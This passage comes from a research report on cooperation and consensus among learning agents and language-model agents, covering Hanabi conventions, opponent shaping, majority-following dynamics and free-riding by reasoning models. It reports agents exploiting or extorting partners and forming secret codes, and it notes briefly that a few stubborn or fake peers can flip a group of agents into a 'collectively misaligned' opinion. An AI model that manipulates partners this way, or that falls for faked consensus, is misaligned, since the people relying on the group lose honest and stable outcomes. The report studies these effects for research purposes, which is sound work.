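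The researchers trained one version of each of three algorithms on each agent's own reward and, except in purely competitive games, another on the group's average reward. Sharing reward removes the drift to defection. In the prisoner's dilemma, A's cooperation changes the sum of the two payoffs at the rate −(1 + *q*) + (4 − *q*) = 3 − 2*q*, which is positive. But in the suite's version of the stag hunt, two of the algorithms trained on shared reward matched their selfish counterparts in training and then scored closer to random than them in the tests, because they had only met cooperators and defectors could exploit them. In Clean Up, where somebody has to stop picking berries and clean a river, only agents trained on shared reward did significantly better than random. Across the whole suite, the selfish versions did better.

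A later contest applied the same idea to language-model agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports that some entries did very well in particular scenarios, but few did well across different settings and partners.

### Conventions that only a training partner knows

Agents have trouble cooperating with partners they haven't trained with, even when neither has a reason to defect. Developers often train cooperative agents by self-play, in which an agent plays with copies of itself, and the copies can settle on any signal that works between them.

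*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game with ten levers to show how separately trained agents can fail to coordinate. Two players each pull a lever and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Two agents trained together through self-play settle on one of the nine and get 1. Agents from separate training runs will usually have settled on different levers, so they match about one time in nine and average 0.11.

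The researchers' remedy, other-play, shuffles interchangeable options during training. The agent's partner sees the nine equal levers in a random order, so choosing any of them produces a match only one time in nine. The 0.9 lever isn't shuffled because it is unique, so all agents trained this way learn to pull it.

The same researchers tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must share information through a limited number of hints. The maximum score is 25. They trained twelve agents with each method, varying the random seed and the network design.

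| Training method | Average score with training partner | Average score with the other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

In the card game Hanabi, one self-play agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took it to mean "play your second". Other-play, a training method that shuffles the colours, made such codes harder to form. Card prediction, which is extra training in guessing whether each card is playable, helped more than other-play when each was used alone. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points when playing with an agent trained with both methods, and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

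Other-play works only if the designer knows in advance which features are interchangeable. Agents trained with it still used some secret codes, such as making every colour hint mean "play your fifth card". Later tests have been harder. *OvercookedV2* (2025) is a cooking game in which self-play agents signal by leaving an ingredient on the middle counter. Every method tested on it failed, with agents stalling or repeatedly delivering the wrong dish when they had an unknown partner.

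A fall in score shows that a convention existed but not what it was. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, measure conventions in Hanabi directly. For every card played, they calculate the exact chance that the play fails, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. Then

convention gap = average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate.

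Agents trained to read hints literally had a gap of 1.57 percentage points. Each later generation could read more into its predecessor's moves, and by the fifth generation the gap was 21.68 points. Human players had a gap of 26.16 points. Their advantage over the agents came mainly from hints that point to a card other than the one the hint touches. No generation of agents learned to use these hints well.

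The human games came from an online community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so players who rely heavily on conventions can still cooperate with strangers who have learned them beforehand. Blocking a convention in trained agents also may not fully remove it. When Fukushima and Puphal blocked one type of informative play, the agents partly conveyed the same meaning in other ways. Blocking several types at once lowered the score by 1.84 points, while the losses from blocking each type separately added up to 0.77.

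### Shaping a partner's learning

In the prisoner's dilemma, an independent learner treats its partner's policy as fixed, so it ignores what it could gain by changing that policy. LOLA, an opponent-shaping method that Foerster and colleagues introduced, instead lets an agent calculate how its own policy will alter its partner's next learning update. "Opponent" here means any other agent, including one with shared interests.

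θ(A) and θ(B) are the numbers that define the two policies, and ∇ denotes the direction and rate of steepest increase. The calculation has three steps.

1. A predicts B's next update. If B is an independent learner with step size η, it moves by Δθ(B) = η ∇<sub>B</sub>*V*(B).
2. A works out its own payoff after that update, which is its objective:
 *V*(A) at (θ(A), θ(B) + Δθ(B)) ≈ *V*(A) + Δθ(B) · ∇<sub>B</sub>*V*(A).
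3. A differentiates this with respect to its own policy. Since B's update depends on what A does, a new term appears. With step size δ, A moves by
 δ ∇<sub>A</sub>*V*(A) + δη ∇<sub>B</sub>*V*(A) · ∇<sub>A</sub>∇<sub>B</sub>*V*(B).

The term before the plus sign is ordinary independent learning. In the term after it, ∇<sub>B</sub>*V*(A) is what A gains from a change in B, and ∇<sub>A</sub>∇<sub>B</sub>*V*(B) is how much A can redirect B's learning.

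If the agents have no memory of earlier rounds, the new term also pushes A towards defection. B changes *q* by −η(1 + *p*), so the more A cooperates, the faster B learns to defect.

Memory reverses the effect. Suppose A cooperates with probability *r* after B has cooperated, and never after B has defected, while B cooperates with probability *q* in every round. Over many rounds A cooperates a share *rq* of the time. B's average payoff is then 1 + 4*rq* − *q* − *rq*², which changes with *q* at the rate

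*r*(4 − 2*q*) − 1.

If *r* is 0, the rate is −1 and B learns to defect. If *r* is above 1/2, the rate is positive for every *q* and B learns to cooperate. An independent learner in A's place would lower *r*, because each act of reciprocity reduces its immediate reward, but an agent that accounts for how *r* affects B's learning has a reason to raise it.

In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, close to the −1 of full cooperation. When the agents had to estimate the derivatives from sampled play, they averaged −1.17. The reported probability of playing tit-for-tat was 81 per cent for LOLA agents and 20.8 per cent for independent learners. The independent learners' average payoff was almost exactly that of constant defection, so a fifth of their pairs cannot have been cooperating. The 20.8 per cent probably reflects situations in which tit-for-tat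 and constant defection prescribe the same move.

Selfish agents would have reason to adopt LOLA, because it earned an agent more whichever method its partner used. With an independent learner as its partner, an agent earned −1.28 using LOLA and −1.99 learning independently. With a LOLA partner, it earned −1.04 using LOLA and −1.54 learning independently.

The researchers also tested LOLA in the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent earn 1 for any coin they pick up, but an agent loses 2 whenever the other takes a coin of its colour. Independent learners took coins indiscriminately. LOLA agents took their own colour about 80 per cent of the time when they could read their partner's parameters. When they had to infer the partner's policy from its behaviour, as agents with different owners normally would, the figure fell to about 60 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from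 indiscriminate collecting.

LOLA's prediction is also wrong when both agents use it, since each calculates as if the other were an independent learner. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent tries to steer the other without accounting for the other's attempts to steer it. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) attributes LOLA's failures to the same behaviour, in which agents act on the assumption that their opponents will respond. This can lead them away from a stable outcome where learning should stop.

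### Varied partners instead of special machinery

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They trained agents on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma with ordinary reinforcement learning. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy defined by five randomly chosen probabilities. It had to work out which kind of partner it faced from the moves so far. The agents learned to cooperate with both a standard algorithm and a new one that the researchers designed.

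Two controls ended in mutual defection. In one, agents trained only against another learner. In the other, they trained with the full mixture of partners but received a description of their partner at the start of each game. The mixture therefore helped only when agents had to identify their partners during play.

To find out why, the researchers first trained an agent only against fixed strategies. It learned to recognise its opponent's strategy during a game and switch to the best reply. This is called in-context learning because the agent's parameters stay the same and only the record of play changes.

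Next they froze this adaptive agent and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion, playing so that the adaptive agent's best reply was to cooperate, even though the new agent kept the larger share of the payoff. Finally, they set two extortionate agents against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more during the game, further training reinforced the change, and both became cooperative.

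In-context learning replaces the learning update that LOLA has to predict. Each agent adapts quickly within a game, which lets its partner shape its behavior, and slowly learns across games how to shape others. These agents cooperate because of the pressure they put on each other, and they don't need to care about each other's welfare.

Weis and colleagues suggest that their training method could scale to large language models, which already learn in context and have trained on varied behaviour. But their agents were small networks that played one game with two actions, and there is evidence that ordinary training makes language models less cooperative.

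### Training language models together

Language models start with habits that small networks lack, because their training data includes a lot of writing about fairness and developers have trained them to be helpful. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether these habits survive when several models learn from their own rewards. The models played a game many times from the same starting conditions, and a standard training method reinforced the moves from runs that scored above the average for that group of runs.

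One of the three games is the repeated prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels. In another, two agents divide several kinds of item, each worth 1 or 10 to an agent. Each agent states how many of each kind it wants. If their combined claims for a kind exceed the supply, they receive shares in proportion to those claims. For example, there might be ten hats, worth 10 each to A and 1 each to B, and ten books, worth 1 each to A and 10 each to B.

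| | B claims only books | B claims everything |
|---|---|---|
| **A claims only hats** | 100, 100 | 50, 105 |
| **A claims everything** | 105, 50 | 55, 55 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, though the rules don't mention cooperation. The third game uses coins, and each agent can send one message per round before the claims.

Several openly available models drifted to the greedy payoff in all three games, although nobody had set out to make them greedy. Neither their earlier habits nor the chance to talk prevented this. Agents trained this way could also exploit OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which was run with little reasoning and cooperated too readily. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) found the same drift in Gemma 2, a small Google model. Two copies that learned independently in the prisoner's dilemma ended up defecting against each other.

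These results count against the idea that in-context learning is enough to produce cooperation, since language models can learn in context and still defected. They are consistent with Weis and colleagues' control without fixed strategies, in which learners that met only other learners also defected. The obvious next experiment would be to add a wide mixture of fixed strategies to language-model training.

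LOLA itself is impractical at this scale because, as Piche and colleagues point out, its computing cost grows with the square of the number of parameters. They adapted a cheaper method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for an agent than that agent's average prospects at that point. Write *a*(*t*) and *b*(*t*) for the advantages of A's action in round *t* to A and to B. Ordinary training reinforces the action in proportion to *a*(*t*). Advantage Alignment uses

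*a*(*t*) + βγ × *b*(*t*) × (sum of A's earlier advantages, with recent ones counting more),

where β sets the strength of the effect and γ, the discount factor, sets how much later rewards count. If A has done well lately, the sum is positive, and training reinforces actions that help B. If A has done badly, the sum is negative, and training reinforces actions that hurt B. The formula therefore builds in reciprocity. The resulting agents earned more together than ordinarily trained ones and withstood greedy partners, including one that trained specifically against them. During training, though, each agent's update needs the other's rewards, which rival companies would be unlikely to share.

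Garcia Segura and colleagues avoided derivatives in another way. They paired an ordinary learner, which updated every 20 rounds, with a shaper that updated every 100. The shaper received a running count of past outcomes, so it could learn how its own play changed its partner over several updates. It used this influence to increase its own reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, it learned to steer the partner into being exploited. In the stag hunt, and in a modified dilemma that favoured cooperation, it steered the partner towards joint benefit.

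### Learning as a system with tipping points

Most of these studies report where training ended. Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025), in *Collective cooperative intelligence*, argue that researchers should map the whole process, as physicists and ecologists do with systems that can settle into more than one state. Full simulations are noisy and expensive, so they replace the learning algorithm with an equation for its average behaviour. At each step,

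new probability of an action ∝ old probability × exp(learning rate × advantage).

In the stag hunt above, hunting stag pays A more than hunting hare only if B's probability of hunting stag, *q*, is above 3/4. Learning therefore changes A's own probability, *p*, at the rate 4*q* − 3, raising it when *q* is above 3/4 and lowering it when *q* is below. If both agents learn this way in small, equal steps, they end up hunting stag if *p* + *q* starts above 1.5 and hare if it starts below. The starting points that lead to an outcome are its basin of attraction. The basin for stag covers one eighth of all possible starting points, so cooperation is unlikely from a random start, though it is stable once reached. The prisoner's dilemma without memory has only one basin, which leads to defection.

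Barfuss and colleagues apply the idea to two agents that play a public goods game in an environment that can collapse. Each defector adds 10 percentage points to the risk of collapse at every step. After a collapse, each agent loses 5 per step, and the environment has a 1 per cent chance of recovering at each step.

The outcome depends on the discount factor, γ. A reward *t* steps away counts for γ*ᵗ* of its value, so a loss ten steps ahead has about 3 per cent of its full weight when γ is 0.7, and about 20 per cent when γ is 0.85. Below 0.7 the agents always learned to defect, and above 0.85 they always learned to cooperate. In between, both outcomes were stable, and the starting policies determined which followed. Averaging over many runs hides this, because the average level of cooperation rises smoothly with γ while each run ends in either cooperation or defection.

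Patience can make agents less cooperative. Leibo and colleagues found that more patient agents, those with a higher discount factor, were more aggressive in Gathering because the benefit of removing a rival comes later. In the collapsing environment, the damage from defecting comes later, so patience favours cooperation.

A group's history can also affect whether its agents cooperate. When Barfuss and colleagues slowly raised the discount factor during learning, the agents switched to cooperation at about 0.83. When they lowered it again, the agents kept cooperating until it reached 0.7. Physicists call this dependence on past conditions hysteresis. It suggests that a temporary change in conditions could establish cooperation that continues after the change ends, and that restoring the old conditions may not bring back cooperation once a group has switched to defection.

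Learning slows down near the boundary between two basins. It took roughly ten times as long at a discount factor of about 0.75 as at high values. Two runs with nearly identical starts seemed to have settled after about 180 steps, stayed there for more than 200 steps, and then went to opposite extremes. A researcher who stopped at step 300 would have wrongly reported a stable result.

Ecologists use such slowing as an early warning of collapse, and Barfuss and colleagues propose watching for it in groups of learning agents. They demonstrated the slowing with two agents, two states of the world and no randomness in the learning. They think it highly likely that large systems behave similarly, but regard the conditions under which this happens as an open question. Randomness alone could change the results, since they cite work in which noise in the learning process made cooperation considerably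 easier to learn.

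## How a group settles on one choice without instructions

The agents in the previous section learned from rewards to cooperate or defect, often over millions of steps. Language-model agents can settle on a shared choice without rewards or further training, because many models tend to pick whatever most others have picked. Equations from the physics of magnets describe this process and predict when a group will agree and how hard it will be to change that choice afterwards.

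### Two meaningless options

In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) gave groups of agents a choice between two letters, k and z. Half of each group started with k and half with z. At every step, the software picked one agent at random and showed it a list of all the others, under random names, with the letter each one supported. The prompt called the others "friends" and asked the agent which opinion it wanted to support. It did not mention agreement, and agents earned nothing for matching. Agents had no memory of earlier steps and could not see their own previous choices.

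Models often favor one label over another, so the researchers randomly swapped the letters k and z between steps. This cancelled out the models' mild preferences between the two letters, but it did not work for "yes" and "no" because the models favored "yes" too strongly.

The state of the group is its average opinion,

*m* = (number supporting the first option − number supporting the second) / *N*,

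which runs from −1 to 1. The coordination level is |*m*|, the same number without its sign. If 30 of 50 agents support k and 20 support z, *m* is 0.2 and so is the coordination level. A level of 1 means that everyone agrees.

With 50 agents and time for each to update about ten times, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Groups using Llama 3 70B moved towards agreement but did not reach it in time.

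### The majority force

To explain these differences, the researchers measured how likely an agent is to choose the first option at each value of *m*. For nine of the ten models they tested, the answer closely followed

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1],

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which went slightly against small majorities. The number β is the majority force. At β = 0 an agent picks at random whatever the others do, and the larger β is, the more reliably it joins even a narrow majority.

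Take the group in which 30 of 50 agents, or 60 per cent, support k. If β is 0.8, the next agent to update picks k with probability 0.58. That is less than k's current share, so the majority tends to shrink. If β is 1.5, the probability is 0.65 and the majority tends to grow. In general, over one round in which each agent updates once on average, *m* changes by about tanh(β*m*) − *m*. It stops changing, apart from random fluctuations, when

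*m*\* = tanh(β*m*\*).

When β is below 1, the only solution is *m*\* = 0, an even split. When β is above 1, the even split becomes unstable and two new solutions appear, one for each option. At β = 1.5 they are about 0.86 and −0.86, so 93 per cent of the agents support the same letter, which is determined by chance.

That still leaves three or four dissenters in a group of 50. The group reaches full agreement only if all of them happen to support the majority at the same moment, which becomes less likely as the group grows. The formula gives the following average numbers of dissenters once a group has settled.

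| Majority force β | Dissenters among 50 agents | Dissenters among 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 71 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 21 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| 3.5 | less than 0.1 | 0.9 |

When nearly everyone agrees, an updating agent dissents with probability of about e<sup>−2β</sup>, so the group has roughly *N*e<sup>−2β</sup> dissenters. This falls to one when β = (ln *N*)/2. De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold from the size of the random fluctuations around *m*\*. It is about 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.45 for 1,000. A group can therefore behave in three ways:

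- If β is below 1, neither option gains a lasting lead.
- If β is between 1 and about (ln *N*)/2, one option leads but some agents keep dissenting. Full agreement needs a rare fluctuation, and the average wait for one grows exponentially with *N*.
- If β is above about (ln *N*)/2, the group soon agrees completely. The time this takes grows only with the logarithm of *N*.

The formula for *P*(*m*) also describes the Curie-Weiss model of a magnet, in which each atom's spin points up or down and tends to align with the average of the rest. In this model, β is the inverse of temperature, so a magnet that is too hot loses its order just as a group with a low β does.

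### How large a group can agree

For most of the models, β fell as the group grew. The threshold rises with *N*, so the two eventually meet. The size at which they meet is called the critical group size, *N*<sub>c</sub>, where β(*N*<sub>c</sub>) = (ln *N*<sub>c</sub>)/2.

| Model | Estimated critical group size |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 |
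| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000, the largest group tested |

All four models date from April to June 2024, and the oldest of the ten in the study dates from mid-2023, so the figures are weak evidence about the agents that companies deploy now. The 2026 version in *Science Advances*, *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, reports limits for the same generation of models.

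To illustrate the limit, the researchers started with 150 agents using Llama 3 70B and split the group whenever its members failed to agree. Each part then faced a new decision and split again if its members disagreed. The process ended with small groups that stayed together. One group of 25 agreed quickly.

Under this test, a group fails if even one agent dissents. A group of 1,000 with a majority force of 3 is over its limit, yet the formula predicts fewer than three dissenters. Many practical decisions need only a clear majority, and for those the limit would be considerably higher.

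The limit rose with the models' scores on a general knowledge test, which the researchers take as a sign that coordination depends on intelligence. Their control experiment complicates this. When asked for the most frequent letter in plain lists of 501 letters with nearly equal counts, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80 per cent of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 75 per cent. GPT-3.5 Turbo could therefore find the majority at least as well as GPT-4 Turbo, but did not join it when the prompt only asked for an opinion. The majority force seems to measure an inclination to conform more than an ability to count, and developers' training choices could affect that inclination.

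Llama 3 70B's response curve also depends on the wording of the prompt. Two of five versions produced a very different curve, so the model's limit of 30 may not hold under another prompt. GPT-4 Turbo's curve varied much less.

The phrase "beyond human scale" refers to Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 150 to 200 relationships. The comparison is loose because people in groups of that size know one another, while the agents only read a list. No choice in the experiment is correct, so an agent never has to decide whether the majority is mistaken. The agents also have no memory and nothing to lose. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the results show one basic ingredient of coordination, but do not show that agents can work together on complex tasks.

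### Conventions that form pair by pair

Agents in a large population rarely see what everyone else is doing. In the naming game, which researchers have long used to study how words and customs spread, each agent learns only from the partners it meets.

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran the game with groups of 24 agents, using three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick a name from a list of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent can see the choices and results from its last five meetings. This is the folder problem from the start of the report, played repeatedly with changing partners. Unlike the agents choosing between k and z, these agents have a reason to match, but only with their current partner.

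With all four models, the whole group settled on a single name. Groups using three of the models did so within 15 rounds, while those using Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters. The agents formed these group-wide conventions even though the prompt never mentioned a population. It described a game of 100 rounds between Player 1 and Player 2 and asked what Player 1 should pick.

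*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) repeated the game with 12 models. The models that settled on one choice did so 2 to 28 times as fast as the standard mathematical version of the game, which takes a median of 2,076 interactions.

### Preferences that appear only in the group

Some letters became the convention much more often than others, even though the letters are interchangeable and each should have an equal chance. This was partly because, when agents could choose from the whole alphabet, their first choice was usually A, and the group settled on A.

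Ashery and colleagues also found that groups could favour one name when individual agents had no preference. When they asked Llama 3.1 70B to choose between Q and M with no history, it picked M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is consistent with an even chance. After one meeting, it nearly always kept its name if the two agents had matched and switched to its partner's if they had not. Averaged over the possible histories, its choices were still balanced.

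The agents began to favour M at the third meeting. An agent that had failed to match its partner twice, and had just played Q against M, switched to M 85 per cent of the time. One that had just played M against Q switched to Q only 45 per cent of the time. An agent with no preference would switch equally often in both cases. Over all the likely histories, the probability of choosing M rose to 56 per cent. More agents then met partners who used M, and the advantage grew until M became the convention. A test of a single agent without any history would have missed this preference.

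Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied how such biases depend on the size of the group. They used four models and 11 pairs of socially loaded words. With two words and a memory of five meetings, an agent can have only 1,365 different histories, so the researchers extracted each model's choice probabilities for every history and used them to simulate populations without calling the model again.

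Interaction sometimes strengthened an individual preference, sometimes created one, and sometimes reversed it. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". Models with similar individual tendencies could also settle on different words. Given a choice between "her" and "his", populations using Qwen and Phi-4 settled on "her", while those using GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

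Larger populations were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", groups of three settled on "African" in 60 per cent of runs, groups of ten in 72 per cent, groups of 100 in 98 per cent and groups of 1,000 in effectively 100 per cent. A few lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but luck averages out as the group grows, so even a slight collective preference prevails. The size at which the outcome became certain varied from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

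The naming game result seems to contradict the finding that large groups choosing between k and z stop agreeing, but the two designs differ in what an agent reads. In the k and z experiment, the list gets longer as the group grows, and the majority force in the older models weakened as lists got longer. In the naming game, an agent sees five meetings however large the population is. Some large populations still failed to settle. Llama agents choosing between "old" and "young", or between "less" and "more", could remain in a mixture of both.

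### How many committed agents overturn a convention

In most mathematical models, consensus is permanent once reached, according to the primer *The emergence of consensus*. But human customs change, sometimes because a small group refuses to follow them. Researchers imitate this with a committed minority, a set of agents that always use an alternative name. The critical mass is the smallest committed minority that gets everyone else to switch to that name.

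In a laboratory experiment with people, similar to the naming game, the critical mass was about 25 per cent of the group. Theoretical estimates range from 10 to 40 per cent. Ashery and colleagues filled every AI agent's memory with successful uses of one name, then added agents committed to another. The critical mass ranged from 2 per cent for Llama 3 70B, or one agent in a group of 48, to 67 per cent for Llama 2.

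Even with the same model, the size of the minority needed to overturn a convention depended on which name the group already used. It took a larger minority to overturn a convention based on the name that groups tended to favour. In groups using Llama 3.1, a convention based on the less favoured name collapsed even without any committed agents. For most models, the researchers looked for a change within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might succeed given more time.

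The later benchmark of 12 models produced estimates of critical mass for only seven of them, and none fell within the range it gives for people, 21 to 25 per cent. In one run, six committed agents in a population of 24, exactly 25 per cent, took over an established convention after 162 interactions, but that example makes the models look more like people than the estimates do. These experiments don't support a designer's assumption that an agent population is safe from any minority below a quarter.

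### Groups that settle against their own leaning

Names and letters have no merits of their own. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the majority experiment with 100 pairs of opinions that models may care about, such as renewable energy against fossil fuels, and a few everyday ones such as pizza against pasta. They used nine newer models in groups of 50. The response curve needed one more number,

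*P*(*m*) = ½{tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1},

where *h* is the model's bias. A positive *h* favours the first opinion, which we can call A, and a negative one favours the second, B.

Conformity and bias work against each other when the majority holds the opinion that the model disfavours. Suppose β is 2 and *h* is 0.1. An agent facing an evenly divided group then picks A 60 per cent of the time. The settled states are the solutions of

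*m* = tanh[β(*m* + *h*)],

and two of them are stable. At *m* = 0.97 almost everyone supports A. At *m* = −0.93 almost everyone supports B, although each agent leans the other way. The dividing line is at *m* = −0.20, so a group in which more than about 60 per cent start with B will usually end up there. A larger bias removes the second state. It exists only if β is above 1 and

|*h*| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

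where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The limit on |*h*| is about 0.27 when β is 2 and 0.43 when β is 3, so the more strongly agents conform, the larger the bias that a majority can override.

One of the pairs was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups of Google's Gemma 3 27B always moved to self-identification when they started evenly split. When 70 per cent started with biological sex classification, some runs ended with that opinion and others with self-identification. When 90 per cent did, virtually all runs stayed with biological sex classification. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B moved to self-identification from every starting split. With renewable energy and fossil fuels, Gemma always ended up with renewable energy because its bias was too strong.

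More than 60 per cent of the pairs met the condition for a second stable state in Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60 per cent in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30 per cent in GPT-5 mini. To test the prediction, the researchers started groups with 95 per cent of agents on the disfavoured side, using 20 pairs for each model. The groups mostly stayed there when the formula predicted they would and returned to their usual opinion when it predicted they would not.

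The paper calls the disfavoured state collective misalignment, meaning that a group holds the opposite of what it would have chosen from an even start, whether or not that choice would have been good. For example, a group that leans towards pizza but settles on pasta is misaligned. The result matters for safety because a model's good behaviour when tested alone may be a leaning of this kind, and the same pull towards agreement could help a group accept a false answer or copy a member's cheating. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) also found, in simplified debates, that bias and conformity together can lock a group into one side.

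### Why removing the cause may not undo the change

These groups also show hysteresis, meaning that their behavior depends on past conditions, as it did for the learning agents in the collapsing environment described earlier. Learning had changed those agents' policies, but the agents in the opinion experiments don't learn or remember anything, and the only record of the past is their current opinions.

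In the example with β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, nearly all of the 50 agents support A at first. Stubborn agents that always support B then join them. The original agents read a list that includes the newcomers, so they see a smaller majority for A. According to the equations, most keep supporting A until there are about 15 stubborn agents, and then switch to B. If the 15 then leave, the agents, model and prompt are the same as at the start, but the group keeps supporting B. Each agent now reads a list on which nearly everyone supports B, and *m* = −0.93 is also stable under the original conditions. About six stubborn supporters of A would be enough to bring the group back, because the agents already lean towards A.

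De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues carried out this experiment with Gemma 3 27B. On the question of gender and sex, they added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50, and the group kept its new opinion after the stubborn agents left. On energy, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect. They also varied the number of stubborn agents gradually, from 30 for one side through zero to 30 for the other and back again, and the group switched opinion at a different point in each direction. Across models and pairs of opinions, the switches happened close to the points the equations predicted. In some cases, stubborn agents equal to less than 10 per cent of the group were enough to cause a switch.

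An attacker might not need that many, because agents respond to the opinions they see. A few accounts that post often can look like a majority, and a single agent given a made-up list of peers may conform to it.

Several features of the design probably make conformity look stronger than it would be in practice. The agents could not see their own previous opinion, so they had no position to defend. They received only a list, with no arguments or evidence. Models that offer step-by-step reasoning ran with it switched off or minimised. Changing the introduction to the prompt preserved the shape of the curve but shifted β and *h*, and such shifts can add or remove a second stable state for a pair of opinions.

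The newer models also respond differently to group size. In tests of three models in groups of 20 to 500 agents, the majority force stayed level or rose slightly as the group grew, while the bias tended to weaken. If that holds generally, larger groups will be easier to trap in an opinion they would not have chosen, and the critical group sizes measured on the 2024 models may no longer apply. However, the two studies used different prompts and kinds of choice, which could also explain the different results. Running the k and z experiment on current models would show whether the models themselves respond differently.

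## What sustains cooperation when interests conflict

The agents in the previous section gave nothing up by joining a majority. In a social dilemma, an agent that cooperates gives up some of its own payoff, and most recent models defect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six language models in four single-round dilemmas, with each model told to maximise its own points. The newer models defected almost every time. Only GPT-4o, released in 2024, cooperated in about half of its decisions, and even it kept its money about 80 per cent of the time in a public goods game.

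Some models cooperate much more. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, a Qwen model cooperated in every round, whether its partner stayed the same or changed. A Gemma model cooperated 93 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 88 per cent with changing partners, compared with 56.1 and 28.5 per cent for people. The two studies used different models and prompts, so the near-universal defection found in recent, capable models instructed to pursue their own score may not extend to language models in general.

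### Reasoning models and free-riding

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models with and without this ability from four developers. Each model played 100 single-round games of each type. In the public goods game, four players each gave all or nothing, and the total was doubled and split equally among them, so a giver got back half of its own contribution. The table shows how often each model cooperated.

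| Models (without reasoning / with reasoning) | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95% / 16% | 96% / 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96% / 3% | 100% / 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3% / 0% | 23% / 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100% / 96% | 99% / 93% |

Cooperation fell sharply in OpenAI's and Google's models and slightly in Anthropic's, while DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated in the first place. Because GPT-4o and o1 differ in more than reasoning, Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason in steps. With 15 steps, its cooperation in the public goods game dropped from 96 to 33 per cent. This is better evidence that reasoning reduces cooperation, because the model stayed the same. However, GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to ensure self-interest, which comes close to recommending defection.

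Li and Shirado then put GPT-4o and o1 together in groups of four for ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on it. In groups with two of each, cooperation fell from 57.5 per cent to below 50 per cent as GPT-4o gave less. Choosing a model can therefore be a social dilemma, because a user gains an advantage by picking o1 but everyone earns less if all users pick it.

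Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave groups of seven agents a way to enforce cooperation. In each of 15 rounds, every agent joined one of two public goods groups and decided how much of its 20 tokens to contribute. Members of one group could then spend tokens to reward or fine each other, with each token buying a reward of 1 or a fine of 3. The researchers counted contributions of 5 tokens or less as free-riding.

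The reasoning model o1-mini free-rode in 69 per cent of its decisions and contributed 5.4 tokens on average. The four models without reasoning never free-rode, and Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in an earlier experiment. o3-mini is also a reasoning model, but at its medium setting it never free-rode and steadily contributed about 11 tokens.

People in the earlier experiment gave 1.66 punishments for every reward, whereas every model gave more rewards than punishments. A punishment costs the group four tokens in total. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, but it does not take anything from a free-rider.

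Switching reasoning off no longer restores cooperation. In single-round games run by Tewolde and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash defected with and without reasoning. They speculate that this is because developers now train all their models on text that reasoning models produced. Developers could train or prompt models to be more generous, but nobody can make every user of an open market adopt a generous model. A cooperation mechanism instead changes the rules of the game so that even a selfish agent can gain by cooperating.

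### Repetition

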